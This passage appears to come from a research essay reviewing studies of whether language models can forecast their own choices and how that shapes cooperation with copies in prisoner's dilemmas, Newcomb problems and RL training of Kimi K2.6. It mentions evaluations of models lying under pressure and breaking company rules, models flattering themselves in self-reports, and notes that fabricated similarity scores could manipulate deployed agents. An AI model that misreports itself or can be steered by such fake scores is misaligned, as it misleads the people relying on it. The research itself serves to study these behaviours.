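The strongest evidence against good self-knowledge comes from Blandfort and Pawar, who tested recent models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their nine evaluations included behaviour such as lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. They correlated each model's forecasts of its own behaviour with how often it behaved that way in different situations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track them at all.

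| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description | 0.04 |
| The model, given its rates in related situations | 0.19 |
| Another model, given the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given those questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' forecasts of themselves from those questions | 0.35 |
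| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models predicted their own choices no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their answers also correlated with other models' behaviour almost as strongly as with their own, a difference of only 0.02. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe how AI assistants tend to behave, which they could have learned from text about such assistants.

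Models' answers about themselves differed from their answers about a typical AI agent mainly in being more flattering. Given only a description, models estimated the frequency of harmful behaviours 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a typical agent. A model that considers cooperation the good choice might therefore overestimate how often it cooperates.

Larger models didn't clearly predict their own choices better. On four of the evaluations, the correlation between self-reports and actual choices was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

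These results are much more negative than Binder and colleagues', partly because the tasks differed. Binder and colleagues mostly asked about a short answer to one prompt, which a model may be able to compute internally. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many prompts, and no single internal computation contains such a rate. A model's disposition in one Newcomb-like problem falls between these cases, because it concerns a single prompt but the choice may depend on pages of reasoning that vary from run to run.

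Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* that strong models can also mispredict their own answers to single prompts. They added a misleading sentence to a maths problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved correctly. The sentence changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten, but both models had predicted no change. A model that makes such mistakes also couldn't tell whether reading a record of its past choices had changed how it chooses, making the record out of date.

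In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 0.92 probability that its code would use certain built-in functions, but only one of five samples did. If 0.92 had been correct, the chance of seeing so few would have been about 1 in 5,000. Zeng and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it isn't typical. But across 18 models, they found that the more capable ones weren't consistently better at forecasting themselves. Training improved these forecasts, though the improvement didn't consistently seem to come from privileged access.

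Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also trained models to forecast whether changes to a prompt would alter their behaviour. The models improved even on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data, but Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that this came from introspection. When they gave Claude Opus 4.8 tools for reading another model's internal activity, it forecast that model's behaviour no better than it did from the transcript alone. Access to a model's internal activity is therefore not enough for either the model itself or an outside predictor to forecast its behaviour well.

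*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more favourable evidence. It found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce a separate reasoning trace, so private access to a trace can't fully explain it. But the other models came from different families, so their explanations could have helped less because those models were less similar to the one being explained.

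### How sure a model can be in a dilemma

Two models can forecast their own choices equally well and still have different evidential gaps. Suppose each puts the probability that it will cooperate with a copy at 75%, and the copies sample independently. The first model knows that it cooperates in exactly 75% of runs. It learns nothing new about its copy from its own choice, so the gap is zero. The second is sure that it always makes the same choice and is 75% confident that it always cooperates. It would learn from its own choice what its copy will do, so the gap is 1. Both models would forecast their choices correctly about 75% of the time, but an EDT reasoner should defect in the first case and cooperate in the second.

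The difference is in how uncertain each model is about its *rate* of cooperation. Let *m* be the probability that a model assigns to cooperating, and *V* the variance of its belief about its rate. The probability that both copies cooperate is *m*² + *V*. Therefore:

P(copy cooperates | model cooperates) = *m* + *V*/*m*

P(copy cooperates | model defects) = *m* − *V*/(1 − *m*)

gap = *V* / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

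The table applies this formula to a model that estimates a 75% chance that it will cooperate, or take one box. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the model's belief about the rate at which it makes that choice. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor samples one answer from a copy of the model, with the usual payoffs.

| Uncertainty about own rate | Gap | EDT with a copy | EDT in Newcomb's problem |
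|---|---|---|---|
| 35 points | 0.65 | Cooperate | One box |
| 23 points | 0.28 | Defect | One box |
| 8.7 points | 0.04 | Defect | One box |
| 1 point | 0.0005 | Defect | Both boxes |

The second and third rows use the errors that Binder and colleagues measured for Llama before and after training. These errors are only a rough guide, because an average error isn't quite a standard deviation, and forecasting the second letter of an animal's name is easier than forecasting a reasoned choice. Still, at the usual stakes, EDT recommends two-boxing only if a model's estimate of its own rate is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and even the trained model's error is several times larger than that.

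An EDT model's uncertainty needs to fall only to about 31 points for it to stop cooperating with a copy, so fairly poor self-knowledge could be enough. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that some models might not have even that. A forecast that has a correlation of *r* with the true rate leaves, on average, a fraction 1 − *r*² of the original variance. If the gap starts at 0.65 and *m* stays at 75%, a correlation of 0.04 leaves the gap almost unchanged and a correlation of 0.24 reduces it only to about 0.62, so the EDT model still cooperates in both cases. Using the average behaviour of other models as the forecast, with a correlation of 0.53, would reduce the gap to 0.47, and the model would defect.

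A record of a model's own choices is far more informative than its forecasts, as long as seeing the record doesn't change how the model behaves. After 100 runs on the same prompt, the uncertainty about a rate near 75% is about 4 points, half the error of the best forecasts that Binder and colleagues obtained from Llama. About 1,000 runs reduce the uncertainty to 1.4 points.

These calculations assume that a model's confidence in its self-knowledge matches the accuracy of that knowledge. If the model is overconfident, its choices may follow causal decision theory more closely than its self-knowledge justifies. A model that was wrongly confident it cooperated in 92% of runs would treat its own choice as almost no evidence about its copy's choice and would defect, just as it would if it knew its true rate.

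## Whether models act on evidence that another agent resembles them

How much a model's choice reveals about another player depends on how well the model knows its own disposition and how closely the other player resembles it. Researchers have experimented much more with resemblance than with self-knowledge, because they can describe resemblance in one sentence of a prompt. A model that followed EDT in using that sentence would cooperate when the resemblance made its own choice strong enough evidence of the other player's choice, given the payoffs. It would ignore any resemblance that was not evidence of the other player's choice.

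*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies players who see a single number for how different they are, instead of each other's full source code. The number depends on the policies the players submit. Submitting a less cooperative policy changes it, so even a causal reasoner can have grounds to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues removed this incentive by fixing the similarity score before the models choose, so a causal reasoner should ignore the score.

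### A similarity score in the prisoner's dilemma

Kundu and colleagues used the same payoffs as in the twin dilemma with an uncertain copy: 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. In the prompt, they told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a score for how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told it that the other agent was maximising its own points too and saw the same information. The model gave a percentage for each option, and the game would draw its action using those percentages.

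In an earlier version of the prompt, the only information about the model's similarity to its opponent was a percentage. Some models interpreted this as a general likeness in style or values, some as a correlation between the two answers, and some as the chance that both players sampled from the same probability distribution. These interpretations lead to different choices, so the researchers reworded the prompt to specify similarity in reasoning about decisions.

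When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Recent models also consistently defected in the one-shot dilemmas of *CoopEval*, a benchmark of mechanisms for encouraging cooperation. Kundu and colleagues then varied the score from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at 0%, then a sharp switch to full cooperation |
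| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | None at 0%, then a gradual rise to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, rising to full cooperation |
| GPT-4o | A mixture at every score, with a slow rise |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | A peak of 70% at a score of 80%, then a fall to none |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. With ten samples per score, a model that cooperated every time could still have a true cooperation rate as low as about 74%. The pattern across many scores is therefore better evidence than the result at any single score.

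### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues propose a *similarity equilibrium* to describe how many of the models reasoned. Suppose both players follow the same strategy and one considers switching. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player gains by switching while the other's strategy stays fixed. In a similarity equilibrium, no player gains by switching if the other will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keep the old strategy. At *b* = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at *b* = 1 the players adopt whichever shared strategy is best for both.

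The payoffs from the Kimi K2.6 note show how the threshold arises. If both players defect, each gets 0. A player who switches to cooperating gets 1 if the other follows and −1 if not, so the switch is worth

*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1

This is positive when *b* is above 1/2. If both players cooperate, each gets 1. A player who switches to defecting gets 0 if the other follows and 2 if not, so the switch is worth

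*b* × 0 + (1 − *b*) × 2 = 2 − 2*b*

This is more than 1 when *b* is below 1/2, so both players defect below that threshold and cooperate above it. The payoffs in the similarity experiment are all one point higher, which leaves the threshold unchanged.

An EDT agent has the same threshold, because *b* is the evidential gap. If the other player would otherwise defect, that player cooperates with probability *b* when the agent switches to cooperating and with probability 0 when the agent doesn't. Kundu and colleagues offer the similarity equilibrium as a description of behaviour and leave open whether an ideally rational agent should follow it. They also construct a game resembling rock-paper-scissors that has no such equilibrium for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1.

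A model that treated the score as *b* would be indifferent at 50% and cooperate from 60%, the next score tested. The six orderly models therefore switched at the score the equilibrium predicts or up to two steps later. Some of the delay may come from a different reading of the score. If 80% means that the players make the same choice 80% of the time, whichever choice that is, the gap is only 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The threshold is then a score of 75%, and a model would start cooperating at 80%.

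Both readings appear in the models' reasoning. At a score of 40%, Qwen assumed that the other player would copy it with probability 0.4 and otherwise defect. It valued cooperating at 0.8 and defecting at 1.0, and calculated that it should switch to cooperating at 50%. At a score of 80%, Claude Haiku valued cooperating at 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The last term is correct only if a player who doesn't match Haiku does the opposite.

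At the threshold score of 50%, Kimi calculated in two samples that cooperating and defecting were worth the same. It cooperated in one because mutual cooperation was attainable, and defected in the other because defecting had the better worst case.

Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning made the switch sharper. Cooperation rose over the widest range of scores at low effort and changed most abruptly at high effort, close to the equilibrium strategy. This suggests that at least some of the gradual rises in the table came from incomplete calculation rather than a stable preference for mixing the two options.

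### Changes to the payoffs and the wording

Changing the payoffs can distinguish between the two readings. In the original game, cooperating costs a player one point and gives the other player two. An EDT agent cooperates when the gap exceeds the cost divided by the benefit, which is 1/2 in this game. Kundu and colleagues kept the cost at one point and raised the benefit to five and then to ten.

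| Benefit to the other player | Threshold if the score is the gap | Threshold if the score is the rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |

With the higher benefits, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly all the time once scores reached between 10% and 30%. These thresholds fit the second column but are far too low for the third. Multiplying every payoff by three or ten made no qualitative difference, as EDT predicts, because the ratio of cost to benefit stays the same. Mere friendliness towards similar agents would not explain why cooperation followed the payoffs this closely.

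GPT 5.4 mini kept defecting under all these payoffs. Claude Haiku cooperated at lower scores when the benefit rose, but it still cooperated less at very high scores.

Other changes to the prompt had effects that no decision theory explains. A score of 70% similar means the same as 30% different, but when the prompt gave the score as a difference, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku never cooperated. DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, while Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini hardly changed. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. They may have treated the hidden score as high, though its existence is little evidence of that.

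A game with three players was harder for the models. Each could contribute one point to a pool, which grew by half and was then shared equally, so every contribution returned half a point to each player. If each of the others follows with probability *b*, contributing changes a player's payoff by

−1 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 × *b* = *b* − 0.5

The threshold is again 1/2. Gemini contributed at high rates from a score of 60%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku never contributed. Kundu and colleagues note that at 50% similarity, both of the others follow only a quarter of the time. This may have influenced the models, but it shouldn't matter, because the benefits add up and only the expected number of contributors counts. It also can't explain failures to contribute at a score of 100%, where both of the others always follow.

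Gemma also apparently interpreted the similarity scale differently in the game of chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each prefers to go straight while the other gives way, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. At a similarity of 0%, Gemma always went straight. According to the rationale Kundu and colleagues describe, a completely different driver won't choose the same action, so there is no risk of a crash. This treats 0% as a guarantee of opposite choices. In the prisoner's dilemma with high benefits, however, Gemma cooperated at scores well below 50%, which makes sense only if a low score means weak dependence.

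### The reasoning behind the choices

Kundu and colleagues used another model to label the reasoning in each answer with any of 17 types of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every score and for every model, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. The models were partly following the prompt, which told them to maximise their own points, but their reasoning still makes generosity an unlikely explanation for the cooperation.

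As the score rose, the models more often described the other player as correlated with them, and then as predictable from their own decision. At high scores, up to 96% of answers included *superrationality*, the argument that players in the same position will probably reach the same decision and should choose with that in mind.

Some of the reasoning sounds causal even when it leads to cooperation. In one sample, Gemma wrote that "the probability that they also choose A0 is influenced by your choice", where A0 was the label for cooperating. Taken literally, this is a mistaken belief about causes, like that of the decoupled agent that cooperates because it thinks its environment copies its moves. But Gemma may have been loosely describing a correlation. The calculation is the same under both readings, so the experiment can't show which belief led to the choice.

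High similarity can also support an argument for defecting. At a similarity score of 100%, Claude Haiku reasoned that defecting was dominant, that an identical reasoner would notice this too, and that both would therefore defect. GPT 5.4 mini argued the same way. Each model settled its own choice first and only then used the resemblance to predict the other player's. This is close to Jeffrey's point that an agent who has finished deliberating learns nothing more about its twin by acting. An EDT agent still undecided would compare 2 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting.

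This argument may explain why Claude Haiku stopped cooperating at the highest scores, since it is more persuasive the more similar the other player is. But the researchers picked these samples by hand, and the pattern wasn't stable. When the prompt named a set of questions that the score supposedly came from, Claude Haiku's cooperation rose steadily with the score and was generally high at 60% and above.

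### Scores that contain no evidence

A score is evidence about the other player's choice only if it measures something related to that choice. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models take this into account by attributing the score to ten different sources. Seven were published question sets on topics such as decision theory, moral dilemmas, personality and career interests. One was behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma itself, and the other two were sequences of coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to each agent. The prompt described each source in detail and told the models to think hard about how much it mattered to their decision.

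The source of the evidence made little difference to whether models cooperated. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated on the basis of matching coin tosses, which are not evidence of how the other player reasons. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random sources as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random sequences matched perfectly. Kundu and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

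The models also had information that should have made them treat the other scores differently. The prompt included how often two agents answering at random would agree. On questions with two options, a score of 60% is only slightly better than chance. A simple correction divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance, (score − chance) / (1 − chance). The table shows the score at which this corrected agreement reaches one half, the gap needed for cooperation.

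| Source of the score | Chance agreement | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions) | 0% | 50% |
| TRAIT (personality questions) | 24.9% | 62% |
| Newcomb-like problems | 34.1% | 67% |
| MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) | 49.4% | 75% |

The correction is crude, because agreement about academic questions isn't the same as agreement in a prisoner's dilemma. Still, a model that used it would need a much higher score from the moral dilemmas than from the academic questions before cooperating. Kundu and colleagues observed small differences that were partly in this direction. For most models, cooperation began at slightly lower scores with the academic questions, the Newcomb-like problems and the dilemma itself, and at scores not much higher than these with the personality questions. The models may have corrected a little for chance, or they may have treated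 these sources as more relevant.

Together with the payoff experiments, these results suggest that several models calculate well with a similarity score without checking what it means. An opponent could exploit this. A model that cooperates with GPT 5.4 mini because of a high score gets 0 points instead of the 1 it would get by defecting, and GPT 5.4 mini gets 3. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores. The opponent needs only a score that the model accepts, not access to the model's weights or a false claim about its habits.

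### Models as judges of their own resemblance to others

In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues had models produce the similarity scores themselves. Each model saw another model's answers to a set of questions, its reasoning, or both, and rated how similar the other model's decision-making was to its own. It didn't see its own answers to those questions, so to rate accurately it had to know how it would have answered. This task therefore comes closer to testing self-knowledge than the fixed scores do.

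The judges nearly always found the others similar. Across the five models and four sets of questions, both measured agreement and the models' judgments of it ranged from 62% to 99%, except that measured agreement on the academic questions was much lower. The judged scores depended mainly on which model was judging, and much less on which model it judged or on the questions. A judge that compared the other model with itself should give higher scores to models that resemble it more. These judges seem to have been generally inclined to call other models similar, much as the models in Blandfort and Pawar's tests described AI assistants in general when asked about themselves.

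The models then played the prisoner's dilemma with these scores. The table shows the average payoff. Each player gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. The judges here had seen both answers and reasoning.

| Source of the score | Payoff with measured agreement | Payoff with judged similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| TRAIT | 1.71 | 1.63 |
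| MoralChoice | 1.73 | 1.73 |

On the academic questions, the models almost always defected when similarity was based on measured agreement, but often cooperated when it was based on their own judgement. Those judgements may still have been right, because two models can reason similarly about a hard problem and reach different wrong answers, and neither answer predicts much about a prisoner's dilemma. But a model's belief that it resembles another agent can clearly change its choice, even when that belief doesn't match their measured agreement.

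Judges gave consistently lower scores when they saw only the other model's final answers, and much lower scores on the personality questions. When they saw only its reasoning, the results were about the same as when they saw everything. Language models trained on similar text explain themselves in similar ways, so a judge may mistake a shared style for a shared disposition.

### Shared identity and shared reasoning

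Instead of giving a model a score, an experimenter can tell it that it is playing against itself. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated public goods game and told them either that they faced another AI agent or that their opponents were themselves. The models contributed different amounts depending on which they were told. A model might contribute more when playing with its copies because it expects them to choose as it does, because it cares about them, or because it thinks they will reward it in later rounds.

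In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, independently varying whether the other player was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choice was correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. The apparent effect of self-recognition was therefore an effect of expected agreement.

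EDT predicts this result, since on EDT a copy matters only because its choice is correlated with the agent's. An agent loyal to its copies would cooperate more with the copy than with the stranger. The result doesn't clearly favour EDT over FDT, because a stranger who reaches the same conclusion by the same reasoning is running the same decision procedure in the sense relevant to FDT. Separating the two theories would require a stranger whose choice matches the agent's for some unrelated reason.

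The models still differed widely. Cuhel and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. One family might take the word to mean choosing the dominant option, while another might take it to mean accounting for the correlation. The researchers could also predict a model's behaviour in new scenarios after observing it in only five to ten, explaining about half the variation on average (R² = 0.51) and up to 70%. This matters for the exploitation view because it shows that an outsider can learn a good deal about a model's strategic habits from a few examples.

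In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of thirteen models that the other players were running the same model. The copies played each game once, without communicating. The researchers rotated the labels of the options so that a habit of picking the first one wouldn't look like coordination. They scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium.

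In two-player games where the copies needed to make the same choice, most models did better than the Nash benchmark. In the prisoner's dilemma, most scored between 0.2 and 0.65. Such a score would equal the rate of cooperation in a two-option game with the payoffs from the similarity experiment, but Sinishaw and colleagues averaged over games with up to ten options.

These scores can't show that knowing about the shared identity helped, because every model received the same information about it. Two copies of a model have the same habits, so their choices will often match even if nobody tells them they are copies. Some models may also cooperate with anyone in a prisoner's dilemma, as GPT-4o often did when the prompt didn't mention similarity.

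Shared habits are a disadvantage when copies need to choose differently. Several of the open-weight models scored below −0.5 in games that reward choosing different options, close to the worst possible result. If two copies read identical prompts and each independently picks the first of two options with probability *p*, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/2 and falls to 0 when both are certain to pick the same option.

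GPT-5.6 Luna nevertheless scored at least 0.86 in these games, so its copies must have found a way to tell themselves apart. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player index to break the tie, but their protocol queries the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts or the layout of the payoffs reflected that difference, each copy could have worked out its own role and predicted that the other would take the remaining one. To do this, the model must predict what it would do in the other player's position, which takes more than expecting a copy to make the same choice.

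Most models lost this ability to coordinate in larger groups. In games between teams of two or three copies with three options each, most models scored below the Nash benchmark in nearly every game type. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of cost, so newer systems may do better.

### Resemblance combined with self-knowledge

None of these studies varied how well a model knew its own disposition. The fixed scores changed only the prompt's description of a pair of agents, and the models usually put the score straight into a calculation of expected points. That calculation leaves out what a model already knows about itself, even though such knowledge can reverse the answer under EDT.

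Suppose Claude Haiku, given a score of 80%, also learned that it cooperates in 70% of runs on this prompt and that the other player is a copy that cooperates at the same rate and samples independently. The copy would then cooperate with probability 0.7 whatever Claude Haiku did. Cooperating would be worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points and defecting 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, so EDT recommends defecting. If Claude Haiku instead used the score as it did in the sample described earlier, it would calculate 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and it would cooperate. A model that reasons this way could appear to follow EDT when an experimenter varies the score, yet fail to respond to a record of its own choices.

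A history of play can provide both kinds of information. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of embedded agents to language models that infer how similar they are from such histories. The agents see either a complete record of their play with each other or a record of how each played separately against the same computer-controlled characters. They consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to evidential reasoning about a similar partner.

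A shared history also shows whether the partner has been cooperative, so a model might be reciprocating rather than responding to resemblance. Kundu and colleagues showed their models only a score to prevent them from forming a detailed picture of the other player. When the agents play separately against the same characters, neither has yet done anything for the other to reciprocate, but their play still shows how the partner tends to treat others.

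A complete record of play also includes the agent's own moves, so the agent can learn its own habits from it. On the causal view, copies that sample independently should stop cooperating as they learn these habits, so stable cooperation is some evidence against that view. But stable cooperation would also be likely if the agents chose so consistently that copies almost always made the same move, or if they noticed the resemblance in the record but ignored the evidence about their own habits.

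## What happens when training changes a model's disposition

In the experiments on similarity scores, researchers changed only a model's prompt. Training changes the model's weights, so it can change the disposition itself without teaching the model anything about how it chooses. A model might therefore become more causal or more evidential for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

### Rewarding copies for beating each other

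*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an August 2026 experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning on 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. In every prompt, they told Kimi that the other player was another instance of the same model. Some prompts presented the dilemma as a story, such as one about market stalls, while others hid it in a small task. In one of these tasks, Kimi wrote a haiku, and mentioning a river counted as cooperating.

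At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. An answer's grade was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. The training algorithm made answers graded above the average for their group of 16 more likely and answers graded below it less likely. Training converged after 70 steps, or 35,840 answers.

A group of four answers shows why this favours defection. With the payoffs from the market-stall prompt, if three answers cooperate and one defects, each cooperator earns 1, 1 and −1 against the others, while the defector earns 2 against each cooperator.

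| Answer | Average points | Difference from the group's average of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three cooperators | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| The defector | 2.00 | +1.25 |

Training makes defection more likely, although all four would have earned 1 point by cooperating. If the answers in a group all cooperate or all defect, each scores the average and nothing changes. In any mixed group of *n* answers, defectors score (*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1) points more than cooperators, which is 1.13 points in a group of 16. Half the prompts strengthened the pressure to defect because they gave a lone defector 10 points instead of 2. On those prompts, one defector among 15 cooperators scores 9.1 points more than they do.

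Raw scores would favour defection too. If Kimi cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating answers in a large group average 0.8 points and defecting answers average 1.8. Subtracting the average mainly reduces noise.

Training favours defection because all the answers in a group come from the same weights, so comparing them holds Kimi's disposition fixed. An EDT agent that knows its exact rate of cooperation also holds its disposition fixed when it compares actions. A commenter on the note made a similar point about such training, arguing that the tickle defence applies to the process that assigns the reward.

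Training would instead favour cooperation if copies were rewarded for their pair's total points, because two cooperators would earn 2, a mixed pair 1 and two defectors 0. The original payoffs would also favour cooperation if each copy played against another with the same random seed, because their answers would always match.

### What changed in Kimi K2.6

Training changed Kimi's views about decision theory as well as its play. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the EDT-only option to the CDT-only option and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of its EDT-only answers.

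Random inconsistency can't easily explain this. If each of the 26 changes had been equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of at least 24 going towards CDT would be about 1 in 190,000. Only 3 of the 24 questions involved prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor and 8 involved several parties, so the change extended well beyond the training prompts.

After training, Kimi was at most very slightly worse at decision theory, and it still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly. Among existing models, preference for EDT rises with capability, but here training changed Kimi's preference while its capability stayed nearly constant.

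The new attitude also depended on how the researchers worded the question. Kimi answered yes to "Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma?" in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 after. But when they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered yes in none of 20 samples either before or after training. Its reasoning suggests that mentioning the forum led it back to the conclusion that cooperation is rational.

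Mentioning LessWrong didn't always cancel the effect. One DTBench question describes the forum's preference for one-boxing and asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Kimi chose CDT in 11.8% of samples before training and 25.4% after.

Three samples of Kimi's reasoning about the market stalls suggest that it stopped treating the fact that it faced a copy as a reason to cooperate. At steps 1 and 35, it concluded that the two vendors would match and held its price. At step 70, it still wrote that the other vendor would reason identically, but it concluded that both would see slashing the price as the dominant strategy.

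The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment and a design chosen to produce the effect with few resources. They think developers are very unlikely to train production models on dilemmas this explicit. They expect more general multi-agent training to exert weaker and noisier pressure towards CDT, though there could be much more of that training. Developers might be able to override the effect easily by training for the attitudes they want. The researchers have no good estimate of its size in production models.

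A commenter who helped develop DTBench says stronger models have so far favored causal decision theory (CDT) less, and therefore thinks AI companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant multi-agent training.

Defecting in this environment doesn't by itself show that Kimi reasons causally, because an evidential reasoner could also defect if it were optimizing for the training signal rather than the points in the prompt. When the training algorithm subtracts the group's average, universal cooperation and universal defection both produce a signal of zero, so such a model would gain nothing from everyone cooperating. Kimi's answers to abstract questions are better evidence that its views changed.

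### The policies that reward learners settle on

An older theory predicts much of this. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. In one example, other drivers know that a self-driving car is usually careful, so they cut it off more often, even on a day when it drives aggressively.

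Bell and colleagues focused on *value-based* learners, which estimate the reward that follows each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, every act it still takes is a best act given that policy. This is a version of Jeffrey's ratifiability, with the policy in place of the decision.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*, where *p* is the learner's probability of taking only that box. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the other box always adds 5. For any given *p*, taking only the opaque box earns 10*p* on average and taking both earns 10*p* + 5, so the learner can only settle on always taking both. It then earns 5 per round, while a learner that always took only the opaque box would earn 10.

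Bell and colleagues show that in a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players following it is a Nash equilibrium. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, only defection is ratifiable. Other games have several ratifiable policies. Suppose two copies earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. A learner could settle on always choosing B, even though A is better for both.

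These results hold only if the learner keeps trying every act. A learner that stops exploring can remain a one-boxer because it never finds out that taking both boxes would earn more. Similarly, if Kimi cooperated in every sample during training, the algorithm would have no defections to reinforce.

What the learner learns from rewards also depends on whether the predictor reads its disposition or forecasts the act itself. If the predictor forecasts the act with fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary learning problem. With the usual payoffs and 90% accuracy, one-boxing would earn far more on average, so the learner would come to take one box. The same distinction determines whether the tickle defence works.

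Some learners never converge to a stable policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that nearly always picks whichever city currently looks better can't follow that policy, so it can't converge. Learners whose choice probabilities change more smoothly can reach the right mixture in a similar problem if they reduce their randomness slowly enough, but Bell and colleagues construct another problem in which even these learners fail to converge.

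Bell and colleagues' theorems don't directly cover Kimi, because its training adjusted the probabilities of answers instead of estimating the value of each act. The researchers left methods like Kimi's to future work. For the twin dilemma, the group calculation above gives the same result without the theorems.

The source of the reward can matter too. Oesterheld (2019) analyses an agent that tries to maximise its score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of the agent's act. The agent's behaviour then depends on both the decision theory it uses to choose an act and the one the overseer uses to evaluate that act. For example, an overseer who reasons evidentially could reward an agent for one-boxing by giving that act a high score before anyone opens the box.

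### Reward as a rival explanation

The result of Kimi's training fits the causal view's prediction of more defection against copies, but the reward didn't measure self-knowledge. The algorithm adjusted the weights by comparing points, whether or not Kimi could predict its own choices. The researchers asked Kimi which theory is correct, but not how often it expected to cooperate, so the experiment doesn't show whether Kimi's self-knowledge changed.

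Training of this kind could also create a misleading correlation between self-knowledge and causal choices. Suppose a model cooperates in 60% of runs before training and 2% after. Someone who always guesses the more common choice would be right 60% of the time before training and 98% after. The model's forecasts could improve in the same way, just because its behaviour had become more uniform. A researcher comparing the two versions would find that the better self-predictor defects more, although the reward caused both changes.

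The evidential view has the reverse problem, because rewards for a team's total points could make a model more cooperative without improving its self-knowledge. Comparing an older release with a newer one is therefore weak evidence for either view, since the two may have been trained with different rewards. A study of self-knowledge needs to compare models with the same reward history, or change self-knowledge only through the prompt.

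### Whether models notice a trained disposition

If training changes a model's disposition but not its self-description, the self-description becomes out of date. The best-known evidence that a model's self-description can change along with its disposition comes from *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025). The researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to make risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one. None of the training examples asked the models to describe themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that the models, when later asked about their predisposition in choosing between lotteries, gave answers such as "Risk-seeking".

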